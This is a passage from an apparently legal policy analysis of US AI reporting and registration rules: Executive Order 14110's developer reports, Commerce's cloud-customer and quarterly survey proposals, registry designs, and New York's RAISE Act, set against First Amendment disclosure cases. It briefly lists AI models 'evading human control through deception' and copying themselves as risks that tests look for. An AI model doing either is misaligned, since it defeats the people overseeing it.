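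The ACLU argued that its bank's records would reveal its members and donors, as Alabama's demand would have revealed the NAACP's. The Court called this claim premature, because no official had asked for those records. The decision therefore leaves open whether the government could use bank reports to compile a list of an organisation's supporters.

Justice Powell, who voted to uphold the regulations, warned in a separate opinion that a much wider reporting duty would raise serious constitutional questions. He wrote that financial transactions can reveal much about a person's associations and beliefs. The Court quoted this statement two years later in *Buckley*, when it extended to donors the protection it had given to members.

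The banks' customers were in a still weaker position after *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Court held that depositors have no Fourth Amendment right in records that belong to the bank. The Court made an exception in 2018 for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, but in general only the business can object when officials want to search its files.

Hotel owners challenged a city ordinance in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It required them to record details about each guest, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. Refusing was a crime. SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* reports that the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule five to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment.

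The protection is modest. An officer who is refused can write an administrative subpoena on the spot, and the owner can then ask for a review before handing over the register, according to JD Supra's *Hotels Need Not Provide Guest Registry*. Hotels still have to keep the registers, and Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides City of Los Angeles v. Patel* notes that police can also see them with the owner's consent or an administrative warrant. The city attorney told the Los Angeles Times, in *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015), that most of the law had survived.

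Los Angeles also argued that hotels were so heavily regulated that their owners could expect inspections without review. The Court had accepted this argument for only four industries in 45 years (alcohol sales, gun sales, mining and automobile junkyards, according to EFF), and it refused to add hotels. AI developers have a much shorter history of regulation than hotels, so they could probably insist on review before an official inspected their user records. *Patel* would help them less against a periodic report, since a company knows the deadline months ahead and has time to challenge the rule in court.

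### Encryption sales reports

Companies that sell certain encryption products abroad have to report who bought them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the NSA twice a year. Reports on sales from January to June are due by 1 August, and reports on sales from July to December are due by 1 February. People who publish encryption code notify the same agencies, but have only had to tell them where the code is.

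The duty covers a fairly narrow group of products. They include high-capacity network equipment, encryption source code that is not public, products customised for governments, tools for breaking encryption or attacking networks, and some digital forensics tools. For each product the exporter gives its name and the classification number that BIS assigned to it. The rest depends on who received the product, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out:

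- For a direct sale, the exporter reports the recipient's name and address, the item and the quantity.
- For a sale to a distributor or other reseller, the exporter reports the reseller's name and address, the item and the quantity. It adds the end user's name and address only if it collected them as part of the distribution process.
- For components or source code that a foreign manufacturer will build into products for sale, the exporter reports the manufacturer's name and address. If it knows of a non-proprietary technical description of the finished product, it includes that when the product goes on the market. This applies only to manufacturers with headquarters outside a list of mostly allied countries.

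Sales to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom need no report, although the bureau's guidance, *Semi-annual sales reports*, mentions only Canada, probably because nobody has updated it. The regulation also exempts weak encryption with keys of 64 bits or less, products for banking and financial operations, and foreign products made by bundling or compiling source code.

Another exemption covers anything exported by "free and anonymous download". As with public source code, the exporter does not have to find out who the users are, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) confirmed this for mass-market software. A similar recipient-reporting rule for AI models would cover weights sold to named partners but not open-weight releases.

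A company that sells through a distributor often does not know the final buyer, and BIS asks only for names the company already has. This keeps the burden low, but it also lets a seller avoid reporting end users by not asking the distributor who they are. To get complete lists, an agency would have to require companies to collect the names, as the Commerce Department proposed for cloud computing in 2024.

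### The cloud customer proposal

Few developers own enough machines to train a very large model, so many rent them from cloud providers. These providers therefore know something about who is training what, and on 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make use of that knowledge. The rule would have covered "infrastructure as a service", the rental of computing power, storage and networking on which customers run their own software.

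*Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the proposal's two main parts. US providers would have to run a programme to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have similar duties. "KYC" stands for "know your customer", the name banks use for their own identity checks.

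The Commerce Department left much of the second part to be settled later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the definition of a reportable model covered every sufficiently large one, and the commerce secretary would publish the technical limits separately. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* points out that providers would have to judge for themselves which customers might be training such a model. A provider that is unsure has a strong reason to report the customer, since it risks a penalty for staying silent, while an unnecessary report mostly harms the customer.

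The reports could also have seriously affected the people named in them. Wilson Sonsini notes that the department could block or restrict a customer's use of cloud services if it suspected malicious cyber activity, and Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes a power to impose conditions on customers from particular countries. A customer could therefore have lost a cloud service it still depended on, a risk that doesn't arise with encryption sales reports because they cover sales that have already happened.

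The most obvious privacy objection is that the proposal would affect Americans too. A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so an American who rents a small server to host a political website under a pseudonym might have to prove his identity. Under the proposal, the provider would keep his details rather than send them to the government, but officials could later ask for them. Mondaq describes a programme that would collect personal information from prospective as well as current customers, so people could have to identify themselves even if they rented nothing.

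Foreign customers have less protection. The Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad generally cannot invoke the First Amendment, and an American provider would have trouble distinguishing a report on a foreign company's computing purchases from the cash reports the Court upheld in 1974. An American customer forced to give up his anonymity would have a better claim, particularly if he used the server to publish.

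The department accepted comments until 29 April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the New Rules Regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), the proposal implemented Executive Orders 13984 and 14110. On his first day back, Trump revoked Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which had called for the reports on AI training. He did not revoke Order 13984 that day, which called for the identity checks and which he had signed at the end of his first term.

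### Which facts decided the cases

The relationship between the people on the list and the organisation that held it mattered most. California's donor forms and the banks' cash reports were both routine filings to officials that covered people under no suspicion and applied only above a dollar threshold. The Court struck down the donor forms because giving to a cause is a form of association, and upheld the cash reports because it saw a cash deposit as ordinary business. Some customer lists may still be open to challenge. A bookshop's relationship with its customers is commercial, but a list of their purchases would show what they read, and *Lamont* protects readers. The ACLU's claim about its bank records also remains unanswered.

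Demanding names from fewer groups does not always make the demand easier to defend. The Court faulted California for demanding names from all charities when only a handful were under investigation, and suggested subpoenas instead. But the subpoena in *First Choice* went to a single group, and the Court found that it burdened the group's rights. A group that has been singled out may reasonably suspect that officials dislike its views. The demand is easiest to defend if officials can point to a complaint or an incident that led them to the group.

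Confidentiality had little effect on the outcomes. The Court upheld a public list of campaign donors in *Buckley* but struck down a confidential list of charity donors in *Bonta*. A promise of secrecy reduces the danger to the people on the list if the agency can keep it, and Sotomayor would have given it far more weight. But California's promise was unreliable, since nearly 2,000 forms had appeared on a public website.

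California's rule probably failed because the state had collected donors' names for years and could not identify a case in which having them in advance had helped. Campaign reports, by contrast, could inform voters only if they named the donors. A new AI office would not have California's record to defend, and could argue that after an attack it would need to know within hours who had access to the model. But a company that offers hosted access usually has account records already. A legislature could require it to keep them for a fixed period and hand them over after an incident, with a chance of prompt court review, much as Los Angeles hotels keep their registers. An agency that wanted every name in advance would have to explain why such a requirement was not enough.

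## The 2023 federal reporting order and the registry proposals

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from the developers of the largest AI models. The reports were to cover what the companies were training, who held the model weights, and how the models had performed in safety tests. The order did not require information about who used the models, apart from reports on cloud customers, which Commerce pursued in a separate proposal.

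### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to keep users away from these abilities.

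Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Each company had to report on three subjects:

- its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process from sabotage and intrusion;
- who owned and who possessed the weights, and how the company protected them from theft;
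- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

Until federal guidance on red-team tests existed, companies had to report the results of any such tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require them to run these tests, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

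A separate duty required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large enough computing cluster, a group of linked machines, to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Running at that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Officials could therefore compare the two kinds of report and question the owners of such clusters if nobody had reported a large training run.

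The order did not require developers to announce a release. Its first reporting item was training and development, so Commerce could have known about a model for months and still have learned of its public release from news reports. The reporting duty also covered models that a company never released, which makes it broader than the old encryption notice. The question about possession of the weights was the closest the order came to requiring a recipient report.

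### The quarterly cycle

Commerce had 90 days to start collecting reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* says that major developers and providers of computing power had answered before Commerce proposed a permanent system that September.

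The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have made the survey a quarterly requirement administered by BIS, the office that receives encryption notices. It applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. It had no revenue threshold, and its definition of a company included universities and any other organised group of people. A group of pseudonymous volunteers would have had to file if it had found the money for a training run of that size.

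Suppose a developer decided in March to begin a qualifying run in August. It would have to email BIS by 15 April, because the April notice covered everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions, which the developer would have 30 days to answer. If BIS considered the answers incomplete, the developer would have 14 days to resubmit them, and BIS could repeat this until it was satisfied. The developer would have seven days to answer questions that only sought clarification, though it could ask for more time. Further notices would be due on 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A developer that never trained another model of that size would still have to confirm this by email every quarter for seven more quarters.

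The duty to send the first email depended only on compute, so a developer had to report a training run above 10^26 operations even if the resulting model was harmless. For clusters, Commerce raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the phrase about a single data centre. The draft would have excluded clusters with slower links, but it seems to have covered machines in several buildings if the connections between them were fast enough.

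Commerce's draft rule also added a fourth subject to the order's three: "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or to activities and risks that concerned national security. The draft's introduction lists this subject among the order's requirements, but the order lists only three. Under the draft, BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the four subjects, so a developer could tell from the regulation when it had to file but not everything it would have to disclose.

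BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks' work for one person every quarter. This is far more than the five minutes the bureau once allowed for an encryption notice, but it would be a very small expense for a company that can afford such a training run. The number of filers could have grown as training runs got bigger. Commerce expected to adjust the thresholds, which it could do without going back to Congress.

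BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act, on which the rule relied, forbids publishing or disclosing such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Under *Monsanto*, an express promise of confidentiality like this one gives a company a better claim to compensation if the government publishes its secrets, but the claim would be weaker if the President had released them under the defence exception. The promise did not necessarily limit the information to a few readers, because Commerce conducts surveys of this kind at the request of other agencies, including the Defense Department and NASA.

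### Revocation

President Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The comment period on the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), had closed the previous October, and Commerce had not issued a final version. An online tracker still lists the rule as a proposal with no final version, and Commerce seems never to have formally withdrawn it. Companies' answers to the survey are the only reports they certainly filed under section 4.2.

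Trump's order removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the statute on which the instruction was based. People already disagreed about whether that statute allowed the government to collect the reports.

### The Defense Production Act argument

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure supplies for the military. Its best-known powers let the President put government orders ahead of other customers' orders and pay companies to expand production. Section 705 lets the President require reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act, expressly including studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department already used this section to ask companies in many industries about their staff, finances, suppliers and research.

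Commerce argued that AI had become part of the defence industry because makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software were building it into their products, and more capable models would improve them. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies could supply such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could sabotage or misuse them. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and its findings, in the text published by govinfo, refer to "unique technological requirements".

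Commerce's best argument is that a study of an industry does not assume a shortage, because officials cannot tell whether the supply of a product is adequate or safe until they ask. The same reasoning supports repeated surveys, since a survey of AI developers from January would be badly out of date by December.

Mehra (2025) makes the fullest case against Commerce in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded, but argues that the President may demand only information that helps administer the Act, and that the Act exists to make critical goods available. Past presidents used it to get ventilators made during the pandemic, to mine rare earths and to build up the defence stockpile. AI was not in short supply, so in her view the reports were meant to prepare for future regulation.

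Mehra adds two arguments from case law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to find that Congress has delegated a decision of great economic or political significance unless it has clearly done so. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a case about President Clinton's order on government purchasing, the D.C. Circuit looked for a real connection between the order and the purposes of the statute it relied on. She thinks a general claim that the reports would help America against its adversaries is too loose a connection.

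Some of Mehra's argument is unconvincing. She cites fraud, discrimination and job losses as reasons for the reports, but these come from the order's general statements of purpose. Section 4.2 itself refers to the availability of reliable AI, national defence and critical infrastructure. She also suggests that the cost might be high enough to trigger the major questions doctrine, but gives no figure. At $200 an hour, Commerce's 5,000 hours would come to $1 million a year for the whole industry.

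Her argument about the purpose of the reports is stronger. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it called the information vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". Ensuring that products meet a standard goes beyond studying whether they do, and is a regulator's job. Quarterly reports with no end date, and with questions about any risk that concerned officials, also look more like supervising a few companies than studying an industry.

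Mehra thinks a differently written order could be lawful, which narrows the disagreement. A president could, for example, require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses in order to guard against foreign adversaries, provided the order addressed specific threats and real defence needs. On that view, Commerce could probably defend most of its questions about protecting weights from foreign spies. The fourth subject would be much harder to defend, since almost anything about a model pertains to its safety or reliability.

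The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* instead argues that companies may hesitate to build new technology in the United States if a president can declare nearly any industry relevant to defence. It therefore recommends that Congress tighten the Act's definitions. This is a reason to amend the Act, but it has little bearing on what the Act now permits.

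No court decided whether section 705 supports continuing reports on a commercial technology, whether the major questions doctrine limits a president who acts under this statute, or whether the compulsory descriptions of models and tests raised a First Amendment problem. The statute's text probably supports a single survey like the one of January 2024. Its support for the permanent reporting cycle was more doubtful, and a company that strongly objected to the cycle would have had reason to wait for the final rule before suing.

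To revive the reports, a president would also need the Act's powers to be in force. Most of those powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend them to 2031, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill.

### Two designs for a registry

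Congress could avoid this dispute by passing a registration law. In July 2023, three months before Biden's order, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed a confidential register run by a secure office in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department, in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI since 2018, then helped to write the longer proposal by McKernon and colleagues, and her two earlier co-authors collaborated on it. The second proposal is therefore best read as a more detailed version of the first, with some changes of emphasis. Both would collect different information than Commerce's draft would.

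| | Commerce's draft rule | Hadfield and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Training run above 10^26 operations | Near or slightly above GPT-4 in size and capability | More capable than those in use in September 2024 |
| When | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Before public deployment, then a check twice a year |
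| Training data | Not named | Description | Amount, type and origin |
| Tests and abilities | Red-team results | Known capabilities | Functions, and results of the developer's own tests |
| Security | Protection of training and weights | Not named | Standards protecting key components |
| Hardware | Location and power of large clusters | Not named | General description |

Neither register would hold model weights, and Hadfield and colleagues also rule out handing over training data files. Both proposals would keep commercial details, such as training methods, confidential. Hadfield and colleagues contrast this with the draft EU law of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database.

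Neither proposal requires a list of users. This is slightly odd in the earlier one, which describes it as a problem that the public cannot find out "to whom those models may be made available" but does not include recipients in the information to be collected. The omission makes that proposal much easier to defend under the cases on membership and donor lists.

McKernon and colleagues ask for more items than the 2023 proposal, though developers would have to keep entries up to date only for the most capable models in a family. The twice-yearly check is lighter than Commerce's quarterly cycle, and developers would know the questions in advance. But a register that opens an entry only before deployment would miss a model that a company uses solely for its own research, which Commerce's draft would have covered.

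Both registers also depend on developers reporting themselves. Hadfield and colleagues argue that even an incomplete register is useful, since honest companies will sign up and those that don't will attract attention. But an unregistered developer can attract suspicion only if someone knows it exists. The cluster reports to Commerce would have given officials a second source of information, from the machines' owners, who might have had no stake in the model.

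### Enforcement through customers

Under Commerce's draft rule, a developer that failed to report would have been in breach, but its customers could have kept using the model. The registry proposals would restrict customers too. Hadfield and colleagues would make it illegal for companies, individuals and government bodies to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. McKernon and colleagues treat the duty on customers as the main means of enforcement, ahead of fines set as a percentage of the developer's annual turnover.

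A ban on use can reach developers that a fine would not, such as a foreign company with no American office. Customers also do much of the checking, since they will want proof of registration before signing a contract.

Under the same rule, an unregistered model would be unlawful to use, so a developer would need its entry as much as a drug company needs approval for a medicine. If an official could refuse or cancel an entry, the register would work as an approval system. The 2023 proposal would punish "inadequate or deceptive disclosures" with de-registration at a minimum. Someone would have to decide which disclosures are inadequate, and even an honest one could be incomplete because no developer knows all of its model's abilities.

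De-registration would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a hospital uses a registered model to summarise patients' notes. If the office decides that the developer's account of its training data is not detailed enough and strikes the model off, the hospital must stop using it or break the law. In effect, an official would have withdrawn the model nationwide because of a fault in the paperwork. Licensing bodies have this power too, but the laws that create them usually provide for hearings and appeals, and the 2023 proposal describes none. The proposal calls registration a "foundational step" toward licensing where policymakers see a need for it, but its penalty already works much like the loss of a licence.

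A legislature could keep the ban on use and avoid most of these problems by treating a model as registered as soon as the developer files, punishing poor filings with fines, and allowing only courts to order customers to stop using a model. These limits resemble the safeguards that the *Bernstein* panel found missing from the encryption rules. McKernon and colleagues reject licensing and mandatory standards, so such limits would suit their design, but a statute would have to spell them out.

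Open weights raise a further difficulty because the 2023 proposal was written with buyers of a model's services in mind. Someone who downloads free weights and runs them at home buys nothing, yet might count as deploying the model. If so, a student could break the law by running a model that a foreign developer had not registered. An exemption for private use would protect the student.

### Notice before training

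McKernon and colleagues propose a register that begins at deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting earlier, with a duty to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Commerce's draft would have imposed much the same duty by requiring developers to report runs planned for the next six months. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote the paper while Order 14110 was in force and put it online in July 2025, six months after Trump revoked the order.

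Belfield is unusually open about where the notice might lead. As models become more capable, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run, with a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators must provide. Later, regulators could require their own approval and block a run unless they were satisfied that the risk was low enough. The other reporting requirements in the 2023 order would also become stricter. Reports on security would become security standards, reports on data centres would become audits and perhaps inspections, and reports of test results would lead to a "release gate", at which regulators decide whether a company may deploy a high-risk model.

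The main sanction would be denial of access to hardware. Governments could allow only companies that accepted oversight to accumulate the advanced chips needed for a frontier training run. Third parties would again enforce the rule, this time chip suppliers rather than customers, and an unregistered developer would be stopped before it had a model to offer.

Belfield argues that the burden would be small, because only five to ten companies can afford such runs and each carries out one or two a year. No university, start-up or open-source group could raise the money, so the duty would not apply to the lone volunteer in the Debian discussions. The argument assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of compute in a few visible places. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if cheaper methods, or training spread over many sites, made big data centres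 unnecessary.

Requiring companies to report before training is the hardest part to justify. A company planning a training run has published nothing and put no outsiders at risk, and its plans are among the information its competitors most want. A minimal, confidential notice is only a small intrusion, and it gives officials time to check the company's security before there are model weights that could be stolen. Requiring approval before training is a far larger step, because the regulator would have to rely on the developer's forecast of what a model that does not exist yet will be able to do.

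## Registration of large developers in New York and the related state and federal measures

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires each large frontier developer to file one disclosure statement about itself, however many models it has trained. The developer does not have to register individual models, but when it releases one, it must publish a report about that model on its website.

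Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, although she thought it imposed broad duties on large models without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed the rewritten Act on 27 March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the rewrite adopted the compute and revenue thresholds in California's law.

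### The disclosure statement

Section 1428 of the General Business Law forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Because the ban covers development, a company that trains a model in the state has to register even if it uses the model only for its own research. A company based elsewhere has to register if its model operates in New York, as almost any model offered on the open internet will.

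The statement gives every name under which the company does business, the addresses of its head office and each office in the state, and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held developer also lists everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years. Beneficial owners are those who ultimately hold the interest, even if the shares are in another company's name. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more, and many such companies have none. An investor with 6 percent of a private AI company would therefore appear on the statement, but not after the company listed its shares on a stock exchange. The section does not make clear which rule applies to a private subsidiary of a publicly traded company.

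The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owners or the reported information changes materially, as it presumably would if a new investor's stake passed 5 percent.

Large developers also pay all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act, in proportional shares. The section sets no ceiling and does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget contains $10.4 million for the Act, to pay for computer systems and staff. If eight companies split that sum equally, each would owe $1.3 million, but neither assumption comes from the state.

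A company that does not file, or does not correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the costs. Penalties for a full year without a statement would total $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue that makes a developer "large". The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to transmit a document the Act requires. A disclosure statement is arguably such a document. National Law Review describes the two penalties as distinct provisions, and section 1428 expressly states that its penalties are in addition to any others in the Act.

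Section 1428 does not give officials an explicit power to shut down an unregistered model. Under another state law, the attorney general can ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly acts illegally, and might try to use that power here. A judge would then decide, a safeguard that the 2023 registry proposal lacked.

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the details of their contacts. The Act exempts incident reports and reports on internal risks from New York's public-records law, but the exemption does not mention disclosure statements, which name the developers' owners. To refuse a request for those names, the office would have to rely on the law's general exceptions, such as those for trade secrets and personal privacy.

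### The portal and the two enforcers

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the department that supervises New York's banks and insurers, keeps the register. In September 2026 Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as its deputy director for the Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes him as the office's first full-time hire. The registration portal opened about seven weeks after his appointment.

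Under the department's guidance, each large developer has to set up an account and confirm that the person filing may act for the company. The guidance also requires summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its own models to be filed within 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. A company can propose another reasonable schedule, but the office has to agree to it.

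On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced her own unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit was still hiring. DIGIT will therefore handle registration, reports and the daily penalties, while James's lawyers bring the larger cases.

### The public report at each release

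A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the developer's web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. The framework is a public document describing how the company tests for dangerous abilities and protects its unreleased weights.

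The Act's timing is as lenient as that of the old encryption email, and its delivery rule is looser because the developer does not have to send the report to anyone. Officials, like the public, learn of a release from the company's website. DIGIT may consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks, but the Act does not require them to.

A substantially modified version of an existing model needs a new report. The developer's framework must explain how the developer decides when a modification is substantial, so companies partly set the rule for themselves. This avoids the large number of entries that a register of model versions would produce, but a company could use it to present a large change as a small one. A company can satisfy the reporting duty with a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. It can black out trade secrets and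 material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

Developers below the revenue threshold must publish only the basic items. The Act states no fine for those that fail to do so, because the attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller developer's report must include a website and a means of contact, but it does not have to give anyone's legal name. A small group that trained a frontier model could therefore apparently release it in New York under a pseudonym.

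### Whether anyone must name recipients

The Act does not require a developer to name the people or companies that receive a model. A developer that gives the weights to a single partner has to publish a transparency report, but the report does not have to name the partner. A large developer's report covers the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which the company could describe without naming them.

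Incident reports come closest to naming a recipient of the model. A developer must give the date of a critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. If a customer caused the incident, an honest description might point to that customer. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of the weights counts under the relevant clause only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might have nothing to report if a foreign intelligence service copied its model but nobody had yet been hurt. New York officials could then remain unaware of the recipient they would most want to know about.

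DIGIT could try to close these gaps by rule. Section 1428 requires a disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and section 1429 of the New York State Senate's bill lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The examples in section 1429 include information gathered after an incident and "sharing plans and protocols". A rule that required a company to identify the customer behind a particular attack would fit these examples fairly well. Requiring a standing list of every customer would go much further than anything in the text, and the company could cite the donor-list cases against it.

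### The argument for regulating companies

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general case for regulating AI developers rather than individual models. They argued that the risks come from everything a developer does, including its security and its internal use of models, and that one model's training compute is a poor measure of those risks. They suggested that a company's spending on AI research and development could determine whether it is regulated.

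Registering developers rather than models keeps filings accurate for longer, because a company changes its name, owners and address far less often than it changes its models. A developer also cannot avoid supervision by keeping its best model private, since New York's quarterly summaries are meant to cover risks from internal use.

Officials learn little from a list of companies they already knew about, such as OpenAI. The emergency contacts and owners' names are new, but officials still depend on the release reports and quarterly summaries for information about particular models.

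New York's revenue test is also a rough measure of size. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors and train a frontier model without making any sales. Because investment does not count as revenue, the start-up would not have to register unless its affiliates earned enough. A test based on research spending would cover it. The revenue threshold does exclude volunteers, and New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

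Registering the company still leaves some free-speech objections. A large developer that has to register before it can publish weights in New York could compare itself to the union leader in *Thomas v. Collins*. The comparison is weaker for a business that has half a billion dollars in revenue and files every two years, since the form will hardly silence it.

### California and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It has no register but is otherwise similar to New York's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require identical, so a company can write each document once and use it in both states. The laws differ most on how quickly a developer must report an incident.

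| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Register of large developers | Yes | No |
| Report at each release | Public, on the developer's website | The same |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Confidential, normally every quarter, to DIGIT | Confidential, normally every quarter, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |

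New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer determines that it has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The report would probably be due before engineers had finished investigating, but the developer may amend it later. According to the guidance that Infobae describes, a company that has already warned the police of an imminent danger within 24 hours must still report separately to the state.

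Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, with added independent audits of compliance. The audits are a substantial addition because officials in New York and California who read a risk summary mostly have to rely on the developer's own account.

Other states may follow. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and all covered developers to report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, has since defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to reintroduce it.

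### Compelled facts and compelled opinions

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Businesses have less protection when the state makes them disclose facts about what they sell. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission. Under the ruling, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to its interest in preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

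The Court limited this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held by five votes to four that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was a controversial topic. The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed clinics post a notice saying they had no licence. That notice was factual, but it was burdensome and California had shown only a hypothetical need for it, so a state must show more than that a required disclosure is true.

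Two 2024 Ninth Circuit decisions are closer to the AI laws. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content, including whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that this probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies describe their policies in the state's terms and so take a position on contentious questions. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, the same court considered a requirement to report on whether online services might expose children to harmful content. It regarded this as compelled opinion and applied strict scrutiny, even though the reports were confidential.

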